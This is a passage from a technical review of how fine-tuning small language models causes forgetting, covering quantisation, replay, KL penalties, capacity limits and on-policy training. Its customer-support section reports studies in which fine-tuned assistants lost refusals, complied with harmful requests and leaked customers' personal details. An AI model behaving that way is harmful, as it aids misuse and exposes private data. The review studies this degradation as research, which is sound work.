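The models kept most of their physical common sense but became clearly worse at school science. Andreakis and colleagues call the losses minor and say that scores stayed far above chance, which is fair for PIQA. On ARC-Challenge, however, the worst version scored only 2 points better than guessing, and the base model had scored only 10 points better. On CapTrack's scale, even the mildest losses on the two ARC tests would be "major", and the worst would be "catastrophic".

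A tendency to answer everything with a compass direction probably doesn't explain the drop. The testing program compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, so the model did not have to write an answer in the right form.

The version trained only on the basic lake question scored highest of the eleven on both PIQA and ARC-Challenge. It also trained on the fewest examples, 960, so it may have forgotten less because its weights changed less. This is only a guess, because each version was trained only once.

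The StepGame result is more informative about whether a specialised model gets better at related tasks. Both tests are about directions, but perfect or near-perfect accuracy on the compass task brought no improvement on StepGame. Learning to copy or reverse a single word doesn't help with a question that requires combining several relations. The base model also scored close to chance on StepGame, so it had little ability to lose, and a stable score there is not evidence that the specialised model retained ability.

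Andreakis and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on a composition table, which lists rules such as "if x is south of y, and y is east of z, then x is south-east of z". This copy scored 18.43% on StepGame, about 4 points above the base model. The researchers think it had learned to recognise chains of relations in the text without forming any picture of the space.

Training on the composition table did not help with the compass questions, on which the models scored at most 7.22%. Models trained on StepGame itself scored at most 14.43% on them, barely better than guessing. Transfer therefore failed in both directions, even between tasks that a person would probably regard as the same skill.

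In a student project, *Spatial Reasoning Fine-Tuning*, a model with only 350 million parameters improved from 16.0% to 70.4% on 250 StepGame questions after training on StepGame directly. This is weak evidence from a small test, but it suggests that the compass models did badly mainly because nothing in their training resembled the test, rather than because of their size.

Andreakis and colleagues argue that a navigation robot can do without some school science. That seems reasonable, though a robot might well need to combine two directions. They ran the general tests only on the eleven versions and the composition-table model. The final model, which they would presumably put on the robot, was trained on a far larger set of examples, and its scores on those tests could have fallen further.

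### Shopping requests

In *Performance Trade-Offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce*, Licardo and Tanković (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to read requests to change a shopping cart. Given "Can you delet 12 lip balms for me?", the model must return the action (remove), the product (Lip Balm) and the quantity (12) in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. An answer counts as correct only if the format and all three values are right.

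Real requests contain private information, so GPT-4.1 generated artificial ones in English, Croatian and Spanish, with typos, slang and emojis. The prompt also lists the shop's products. Licardo and Tanković trained a LoRA adapter on 3,000 examples, calculating the loss only on the JSON, and merged the adapter into the model.

The model scored 99% on 100 new requests after fine-tuning, up from 82% before. The paper's summary says this matches GPT-4.1, but the results table lists GPT-4.1 at 100%, a difference of one request. The journal version of the same title (2026) used 6,000 examples and tested 1,000 requests. The small model scored 98.8% and GPT-4.1 again scored 100%. GPT-4.1 had an advantage, though, because the test requests resembled the training requests it had written.

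The two versions give very different impressions of how far developers can compress such a model.

| Bits per weight | Accuracy, 2025 | Accuracy, 2026 | Memory, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 98.8% | 3.30 GB |
| 5 | 99% | 98.4% | 1.14 GB |
| 4 | 89% | 98.4% | 1.04 GB |
| 3 | 60% | 97.2% | 0.93 GB |

All the compressed models in the table use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary processors. In 2025, the 3-bit model got two requests in five wrong, and Licardo and Tanković warned of a "quantization cliff". The 2026 results showed no such drop in accuracy, but the researchers had also doubled the data and the adapter's rank, raised the learning rate tenfold and enlarged the test, so it is unclear which change made the difference. The journal version suggests that rounding does little harm to short, regular answers, because a small change in the probabilities rarely alters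 which product or number is most likely. That may be true, but rounding had caused many errors on the same task a few months earlier. A developer should therefore test the exact compressed file that will go on the device.

The speed-up from quantisation also shrank between versions, from eighteenfold to 4.3-fold. In the earlier version, tested on a laptop, the 4-bit model generated 47.9 tokens a second and the 16-bit model 2.6. But the 16-bit model was using 14.39 GB of memory, several times what its weights need, which suggests that something was wrong with the baseline. In the journal version, tested on a rented server with four virtual processor cores, the 4-bit model generated 19.5 tokens a second and the 16-bit model 4.5. This ratio is close to what one would expect if reading the weights from memory takes most of the time. The 3-bit model was slower than the 4-bit one, at 13.0 tokens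 a second, although its weights are smaller.

None of the machines tested was a phone. One used an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre graphics chip. On it, a 4-bit version of the model in another format, GPTQ, cut memory use from 3.27 to 1.93 GB, but speed fell from 44.6 to 7.9 tokens a second and energy per token rose almost sixfold. The researchers suspect that the chip had to convert the weights back to higher precision before using them.

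Neither version tested the model on anything except cart requests, so the 98.8% score doesn't measure how often the model would change the cart by mistake when a customer asks about something else. In the published model's description, *Llama 3.2 1B E-commerce Intent (GPTQ 4-bit)*, the developer rules out general conversation and answering questions, but customers may still type "Where is my order?" into the same box. All the training requests were to add or remove something, and the JSON has no value for "neither".

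### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A developer can avoid forgetting entirely by leaving the weights unchanged and putting examples in the prompt, but this often fails for very small models. Andreakis and colleagues gave the original Gemma model 16 solved compass questions, and its accuracy was 11%. With 400 solved questions, which filled about 14,000 tokens, it reached 20%. Even with equal numbers of examples for every direction, the model tended to repeat one answer. In one experiment it output "south" 3,380 times out of 4,800.

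Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, compared the two methods on three models from the old GPT-2 family, with roughly 80 to 350 million parameters. The task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. With examples in the prompt, the models scored between 48.5% and 53.5%, about the same as guessing. After fine-tuning, they scored between 82% and 87%.

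Fine-tuning may have used more labelled reviews than prompting did, which would make the comparison unfair to prompting. Raja and Vats say that both methods used the same five, but they also set aside 800 reviews for training, and 82% would be a remarkable result from five examples.

They also tested what they called "out-of-distribution" prompts, which put different wording around the same film reviews. One version turned the task into a question, and another replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "good" and "bad". The prompted models' accuracy fell sharply with the new labels, while the fine-tuned models did well with every wording. But the fine-tuned models were classifiers, which choose between two fixed outputs and never write a label, so changing the label words was a much easier test for them. The only task was judging film reviews, so the experiment cannot show whether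 fine-tuning caused forgetting.

The compass experiments suggest that fine-tuned models can be sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Andreakis and colleagues trained one model on questions without instructions. It got 63% right when tested the same way, but only 34% when they put the usual instructions before the questions. When the instructions appeared in both training and testing, accuracy was 81%. An app developer who edits the prompt after fine-tuning could therefore lose much of the benefit.

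A slightly larger model may not need fine-tuning. In Licardo and Tanković's test, Qwen 2.5 3B got 96 of the 100 shopping requests right without it. At 4 bits, its weights would take up around a gigabyte more than those of a 1-billion-parameter model, but it would keep all the general abilities that fine-tuning can weaken.

### Customer support

Unlike the shopping model, whose output goes to a program, a support assistant writes to people, who may message it about anything. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Choudhari and Singh examined what happens when such an assistant gets messages unrelated to its job.

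They fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters, each on 5,000 pairs of real messages from booking support. They used three versions of the data: one with personal details removed, one with personal details left in, and one with the details left in but the two speakers' roles swapped. They then gave the models a series of philosophical questions and harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of prompts that a safe assistant should refuse.

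The base models gave a strong refusal to 42.6% of the harmful requests on average. After fine-tuning, they did so for less than 10% and complied more often. Models trained on personal details deteriorated most, and more than 10% of their answers to the harmful requests were harmful and contained personal information. When asked the philosophical questions, the fine-tuned models often drifted back to bookings, and those trained on personal details sometimes revealed those details.

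Swapping the roles reduced the leaks but did not reliably bring back the refusals. Choudhari and Singh recommend removing personal details before training, for privacy and to limit the damage to safety. This is good advice, but refusals fell even though none of the three versions of the training data contained harmful requests.

Other experiments with harmless data confirm that this is common, though far from universal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 84 of 138 fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. It also reports that a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal numbers. The models apparently still encoded the difference but acted on it less often.

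*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and training data, but by widely varying amounts. Training on code lowered the average refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B by 64.5 points and that of Qwen 3 4B by 0.3. Training on mathematics lowered the Llama model's rate by only 5.6 points. A model's training subject is therefore a poor guide to its safety, as are the results for another model of similar size.

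Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. Afterwards, Gemma 3 1B often complied with twice as many harmful requests, while Qwen 3 0.6B usually complied with fewer. Qwen also responded to fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have become a worse assistant. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters barely changed after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language. Across the models, changes in safety had little relation to changes in general knowledge.

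Refusals are particularly difficult to measure in models that give very short answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on several tasks, including multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, an automatic judge from Meta, marked many of these replies as unsafe, though a single letter would not help anyone commit a crime. A compass model that answers "north" to a request for bomb-making instructions could fail a safety test in the same way.

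In the same experiments, harmful answers typically became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data and then less common again. Only the 1-billion-parameter Llama was worse on average at the end. The fall in refusals that Choudhari and Singh found is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and support models normally write whole sentences. But the apparent damage may depend on when training stops and which program judges the answers.

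### What tests on the task alone would miss

Seven of the eleven versions scored 100% on the compass questions, so Andreakis and colleagues needed other tests to distinguish them. One of the seven had never trained on the road template and still got every road question right, but it had the lowest ARC-Challenge score of all eleven. The other tests also provided evidence against the assumption that a model with perfect compass directions is better at spatial reasoning generally.

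For the support models, a test of booking replies would have missed both the lost refusals and the customers' details that appeared in answers about philosophy. Similarly, when Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its score on a medical exam did not change, but its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

Licardo and Tanković tested their models only on the tasks they were trained for, as did Raja and Vats, so we can't tell from their results whether the models forgot anything. For the shopping model, a few hundred messages that ask for no change to the cart would be a more useful test than a general-knowledge exam, because the shop's software will certainly receive such messages.

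## Small models trained close to their capacity

A small model may forget because it has no room left for anything new. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Forgetting in Language Models* by filling very small models almost to capacity and then training them on something else. They conclude that a full model has to overwrite old knowledge to learn. But they also found that most forgetting happens because ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve old behaviour, a problem developers can do something about.

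### How much a parameter can store

Marek and colleagues start from earlier estimates that a transformer, the attention-based design most language models use, stores 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) give the lower figure in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, and found that the models could store 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter, even with weights rounded to 8 bits.

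Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens instead. Random text has no patterns, so a model can lower its loss on it only by memorising it. The researchers measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the model to encode the sequences. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so capacity does not grow in proportion to file size.

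These figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which another family of transformers, trained to memorise random labels, stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

A model with 6 million parameters can hold 1.5 to 3 MB of information, at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. If pre-training has filled all of that with English, the model can get better at Spanish only by losing some of its English.

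### Replay and the KL penalty

To tell whether a model forgets for lack of room or only because the fine-tuning loss ignores its old abilities, Marek and colleagues used replay. They trained on

L = L_downstream + λ · L_replay,

where L_downstream is the usual loss on the new text, L_replay is a loss on text like that used in pre-training, and λ sets how much the second term counts. If a model forgets even when λ is large, or cannot learn the new text at all, lack of room is a plausible cause.

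They tried two versions of L_replay. One is the usual next-token loss, which rewards the model for predicting the replay text. The other is the KL divergence, which compares the model with a frozen copy of the base model. At each position in the replay text, both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The penalty is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they move apart, especially if the new model gives little probability to tokens that the base model thought likely. Suppose the base model gives "tea" 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3, and the new model gives each 0.5. The penalty is then

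0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) = 0.08.

If the base model wrote the replay text, the next-token loss and the KL penalty push the weights in the same direction on average, but the next-token loss is noisier. If the text happens to continue with "coffee", that loss raises the probability of "coffee" and lowers that of "tea", even though the base model preferred "tea". The KL penalty uses the base model's probabilities for both words every time.

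Developers rarely have the text that someone else's model was trained on, but they can use the model to generate a substitute. They give a frozen copy of the model a single start token, which normally marks the beginning of a document, and the copy generates text up to a fixed length, picking each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. Kinds of text that were common in pre-training should also be common in the result. Developers don't have to write prompts or store old examples. In the models that Marek and colleagues trained from scratch, each dataset had its own start token to indicate which kind of text to generate.

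The first experiment used a model with 2 million parameters, which learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1000, one task after another. Without replay, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. Replaying examples of those tasks that the model had generated itself prevented any forgetting.

### English, then Spanish

The main test of capacity used models with 6 million parameters. Marek and colleagues pre-trained one on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, and another on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text.

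The first model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. For the second, a larger λ protected its English but limited its improvement in Spanish, while a smaller λ let its Spanish improve more but made its English worse.

They also trained small models on mixtures of English and Spanish from the start, until the loss stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss in both languages. This is the most direct evidence for a capacity limit, because these models were never fine-tuned, so a badly chosen fine-tuning method cannot explain the result.

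In further runs, the researchers varied the length of the 6-million-parameter model's pre-training. They fine-tuned each version until it reached a fixed loss on Spanish, stopping after 100 passes through the data if it had not. With a weak KL penalty, every version reached the target loss but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the versions with the longest pre-training never reached the target.

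A model trained for longer is normally also better, so it has more performance to lose. Marek and colleagues therefore pre-trained models of different sizes to the same loss, so that all started out equally good. The larger ones forgot less. This fits the capacity account but doesn't prove it, because a small model needs more training than a large one to reach the same loss. The models therefore differed in both size and amount of training, and long training may make a model fragile for reasons unrelated to storage.

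The same pattern appeared in models pre-trained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on mathematics. At equal pre-training loss, larger models forgot less. But adding a KL penalty with λ = 10 removed most of the forgetting at every size, and had a far larger effect than model size did.

### LoRA on mathematics text

To test replay more realistically, Marek and colleagues used a model with 205 million parameters, pre-trained on 30 billion tokens of web text, or 146 tokens per parameter. They fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics text, making several passes over the text and stopping when the loss on unseen mathematics began to rise.

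Models trained with ordinary full fine-tuning learned the mathematics well, but their loss on general text rose. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or self-generated, and next-token replay led to only slightly more. Models trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than those trained with full fine-tuning.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, had found, by contrast, that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, then measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on those tests, while a LoRA model of rank 64 averaged 50.9%. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on new programming problems, at just under 50%, and still forgot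 less.

After further training on mathematical web pages, their models' scores on the general tests were much closer, at 61.6% for the LoRA model of rank 256 and 61.3% for the fully fine-tuned one. The fully fine-tuned model also learned more mathematics, scoring up to 29.3% on school problems compared with 20.3% for LoRA. Biderman and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning could offer the better compromise on mathematics. So on the kind of text that Marek and colleagues used, the two papers disagree less than the 2024 title suggests.

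The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may explain some of the remaining difference. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method and found this crucial. Marek and colleagues used one small rate for all of them, which may have suited full fine-tuning better than LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but that it can forget more at large learning rates. That exception may not apply to a small rate, so the disagreement is not fully resolved.

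One training run per method is too little evidence that LoRA generally forgets more, particularly as the paper gives the adapter's rank only in its published code. The result does show that using an adapter doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its old abilities. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA also improved performance on the new task but substantially reduced the model's old abilities. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model recovered about 4 percentage points.

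### Verilog on Llama 3.2 1B

Only one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* used a model that someone might put on a phone. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured learning by how often the model correctly predicted the next token of unseen Verilog, and forgetting by its average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

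An assistant model poses a difficulty for self-generated replay, because it has learned to answer users and may not be able to write the users' messages. But when Llama was given only the start token, it went back to producing the kind of text it had seen in pre-training, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program.

With the KL penalty, the model learned Verilog and forgot almost nothing. Results differed little between replay text from Llama itself and text from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. But next-token replay on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss made Llama learn a second new body of text, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions on that text to stay the same.

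This may explain why Thede and colleagues had so little success with general examples in CapTrack, which amounted to next-token replay on foreign text.

The KL penalty is attractive for edge devices because only the developer needs extra resources to use it. The frozen copy takes up memory only during training, and the finished model is no larger than before. The Verilog experiment does not show whether the penalty protects an assistant's default behaviour, which changed most in CapTrack. The replay text consisted of documents rather than conversations, and the three tests covered only knowledge and reasoning.

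### Tokens per parameter in real models

Compact models on the market have trained on far more text per parameter than most laboratory models. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens. LFM3-1.7B, which the American company Liquid AI released in October 2026, trained on 22 trillion, according to the company's *Introducing LFM3* (2026). Meta's MobileLLM-R2 is a recent exception. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *MobileLLM-R2* that they pre-trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, roughly a thirtieth of the number used for Qwen 3 1.7B, which implies about 36 trillion for Qwen.

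| Model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English model, short training | 6 million | 0.12 billion | 20 |
| Model fine-tuned on mathematics | 205 million | 30 billion | 146 |
| MobileLLM-R2 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 trillion | 480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 9 trillion | 7,300 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 22 trillion | 13,000 |
| English model, long training | 6 million | 100 billion | 17,000 |
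| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | about 36 trillion | 21,000 |

The Verilog test suggests that the table doesn't rank the models by how close they are to capacity. Llama 3.2 1B had trained on 7,300 tokens per parameter and still had room for Verilog. LFM3 may therefore not be near its capacity, even though the table places it close to the model that couldn't learn Spanish without losing English.

A rough calculation shows why the ratio of tokens to parameters is a poor gauge of how full a model is. Some of Marek and colleagues' English models had a loss of 3.2, which means that they could not predict about 4.6 bits of each token. Twenty tokens contain about 92 of these unpredicted bits, about 25 times what Morris and colleagues found that a parameter can hold. If a model filled up by storing its training text, even the one with 20 tokens per parameter would have been full long before its Spanish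 training began.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise particular passages until they reach their capacity, and then increasingly replace these with general patterns. A pattern such as a spelling rule takes little space and helps with many sentences. How much room a model has left for a new task therefore depends on what it has kept, how repetitive its training text was, and how much of the task it can handle with patterns it already has. Verilog may have needed less space than Spanish because it has a small vocabulary and resembles other programming languages, while Spanish requires thousands of new words.

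The evidence from LFM3 is mixed. After pre-training, Liquid AI trained it on another 1.75 trillion tokens of conversations, reasoning and tool use, about 1,000 tokens per parameter, so the model could evidently still learn. It now averages 49.4 on the company's tests, compared with 31.6 for an older Liquid AI model with 2.6 billion parameters. But on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, LFM3 answers 7.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.8% for the older, larger model. This is what one would expect if a model reaches its capacity for facts before its capacity for skills, though the two models differ in much besides size.

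Liquid AI calls LFM3 the ideal starting point in its class for specialised models because developers can fine-tune it locally, it runs on any device, and it is capable enough to become an expert. These are reasons to expect it to learn a new task well, but they don't show which existing abilities it would lose in the process.

A model's scores are also an unreliable guide to how much capacity it has left. Zhao and colleagues found that the average score on general tests can keep rising during pre-training after the benefits for later training have levelled off. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, relied on indirect signs of capacity, such as model size and pre-training loss, and did not measure how much information their models held.

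### Why size did not predict forgetting in CapTrack

Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting in models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, although smaller models should forget more if they reach their capacity first.

The two findings are compatible because capacity only sets a minimum for forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause much more forgetting than that in a model of any size, as Marek and colleagues' mathematics runs showed. Thede and colleagues did not use a KL penalty with their supervised fine-tuning, so most of the losses they measured may have been avoidable.

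Many of those losses also had little to do with storage, since a model doesn't need more room to keep using bullet points or answering incomplete requests. Some of the models learned so little law that they hardly needed to make space for it. Marek and colleagues, by contrast, pushed every model towards the same loss on the new text, which forces a model already at capacity to lose some of what it had learned before.

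In the CapTrack results, the Qwen models kept most of their abilities better than the Llama models did. A simple version of the capacity account, in which more training text per parameter makes a model more fragile, would predict the opposite. Qwen 3 4B trained on 9,000 tokens per parameter if it had the same 36 trillion tokens as its smaller sibling, while Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. At 4 billion parameters and above, something other than the amount of text per parameter seems to matter more. The capacity limit may matter more at 1 billion parameters and below, but most of the evidence for it comes from models with no more than 46 million.

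### Over-trained models

Before Marek and colleagues' work, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) showed that more pre-training can lead to a worse fine-tuned model. The study used OLMo-1B, whose developers had published copies saved at different points in pre-training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the 3-trillion-token version was about 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on school science. This put it level with a version that had half as much pre-training.

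They did not see this in OLMo-7B, which had also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 3,000 tokens per parameter for the small model and 430 for the large one, so a capacity limit could explain the difference.

Springer and colleagues offer another explanation, progressive sensitivity, in which a given change to a model's weights does more damage the longer the model has been trained. They pre-trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had been pre-trained for longer. The capacity account does not easily explain this result, because noise contains nothing to learn and so cannot compete for capacity. However, a model closer to its capacity might need more exact weights, in which case the two explanations would overlap.

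They also worked out mathematically how this can happen in a simple two-layer network. It learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But it also gives noise another place to do damage, which raises the loss after noise by 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. The net change is

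(2dγ² − σ) · σ.

For strong features this is negative, so training helps. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning each one makes the network perform worse after noise is added, even though it is still improving without noise. Larger noise makes this happen earlier in training. In the experiments, higher learning rates in fine-tuning had the same effect.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that long pre-training alone does not cause the harm. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of it to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting jumped at the point where its makers began lowering the rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero by the end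 of training in all their small models, and sensitivity still rose with the amount of text, although longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the pre-training itself. They start from an approximation for small changes to the weights:

forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is how far fine-tuning moves the weights and κ is how steeply the pre-training loss curves upwards in that direction. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights where the curve is shallow. At each step, the training program first moves the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss. It works out there how to bring the loss down, and applies that correction to the original weights. This roughly doubles the cost of training, but using it only for the last tenth of pre-training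 kept much of the benefit.

Watts and colleagues pre-trained two models with 60 million parameters on the same 192 billion tokens, one with the standard method and one with their own. After both had learned a set of computer programs equally well, the standard model's loss on general text had risen by 0.5 and the other's by 0.1. Both models were trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter, so that ratio cannot explain the fivefold difference. The second model's advantage remained when they compared models with equal pre-training loss, so it was not just a result of having learned less in pre-training.

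Watts and colleagues then applied the method to OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, for a further 50 billion tokens. Compared with the same amount of extra standard training, the method reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and one general instruction dataset, but it did not help with a music dataset. It also cut the accuracy lost in 4-bit quantisation by 40%. This matters for phones because 4-bit quantisation did more damage to the smaller models the longer they had been trained. They did not test whether the benefit carries over to adapters.

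## Learning rate or training method: the dispute over supervised fine-tuning

Marek and colleagues concluded that most forgetting happens because ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve old behaviour. Researchers disagree about which part of fine-tuning is responsible. Some blame the training text, because supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate answers it did not generate. Others blame the learning rate, which developers usually choose by looking only at the new task. The dispute matters for compact models because lowering the learning rate requires no extra computation, while training on a model's own text requires more and, in one prominent version, works badly on small models.

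### On-policy and off-policy training

A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its outputs. Training is on-policy if the model learns from answers it generates during training, and off-policy if the answers come from elsewhere, such as a person or a larger model. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy because the model learns to continue an expert's answer even if it would never have started the answer that way.

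The usual on-policy method is reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the version that Thede and colleagues also tried, the model generates several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The losses for one answer y to a question x are

supervised fine-tuning: −log p(y | x), with y from the expert,

reinforcement learning: −A(x, y) · log p(y | x), with y from the model,

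where A is positive for answers that score above the average for that question and negative for those below it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B, a compact model. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, tested each on its new task and on six benchmarks of older abilities, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With reinforcement learning, the older abilities barely changed as the new score rose, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached similar new scores only by weakening older abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses in those abilities.

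### Why a model's own answers might protect it

Many tasks have more than one correct solution, and some are closer than others to what the model already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal studied this with a small image network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and clothes. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. They then checked how much it had forgotten about clothes.

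Suppose that, when shown a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "0" and "6" 0.1 each, and "9" 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer. Discarding "9" and rescaling the rest gives 0.75 for "4" and 0.125 each for "0" and "6". In one of their supervised versions, however, the label for every even digit was "0", so the network had to move nearly all its probability to an answer it had thought unlikely. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones,

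Σ new × log(new/old),

is 0.22 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that discarding a policy's wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the always-correct policy that diverges least from the starting one. Under idealised conditions that real networks do not fully meet, repeated reinforcement-learning steps lead to the correct policy closest to the starting one.

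The experiments fit this account. The divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting under both training methods. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%.

They also worked out which labels would make the image network always correct while changing its probabilities least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So even on their account, supervised fine-tuning does not have to cause forgetting, but it can when the expert's answers are far from the model's own.

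Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and, unlike supervised fine-tuning, also uses wrong ones. Two other methods were tested to separate these effects. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and retained about as much as GRPO. The other added another model's wrong answers to supervised training and retained about as little as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the use of wrong ones.

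In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also attribute the advantage to on-policy data, and they found the data must be reasonably fresh. A model that learned from answers it had generated before training began still forgot severely. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting, with less computation than generating them at every step. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the result through the two directions of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning averages over the expert's answers, so the model must learn to give probability to all of them. Reinforcement learning can build on good answers the model already gives, because it averages over the model's own answers.

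### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, but many developers have only a set of examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a way to train on-policy from examples alone.

SDFT uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only the question x. The teacher also sees the expert's answer c, along with an instruction to give an answer of its own. The student generates an answer y, and at each position the training program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token. The stated objective is to minimise

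Σₜ KL( p_student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

though in practice Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues got better results with the divergence taken in the other direction. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. After each step, the program moves them 1–5% of the way towards the student's current weights. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it did not improve along with the student, while using the student's latest weights directly made training unstable.

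The method depends on the teacher making good use of the example. On tool-use questions, Qwen 2.5 7B got 42% right unaided and 100% right when given the expert's answer. With that answer, its probabilities also stayed closer to the base model's (a divergence of 0.68) than those of a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers (1.26).

The main experiment trained the same model on three tasks. Its older abilities are measured by its average score on six tests, which was 65.5 for the base model.

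| New task | Base model | Supervised | SDFT | Older abilities, supervised | Older abilities, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned more on every task and lost at most 1 point to forgetting. SDFT also let one model learn all three tasks in succession, whereas supervised fine-tuning on each new task undid much of what the model had learned from the previous one.

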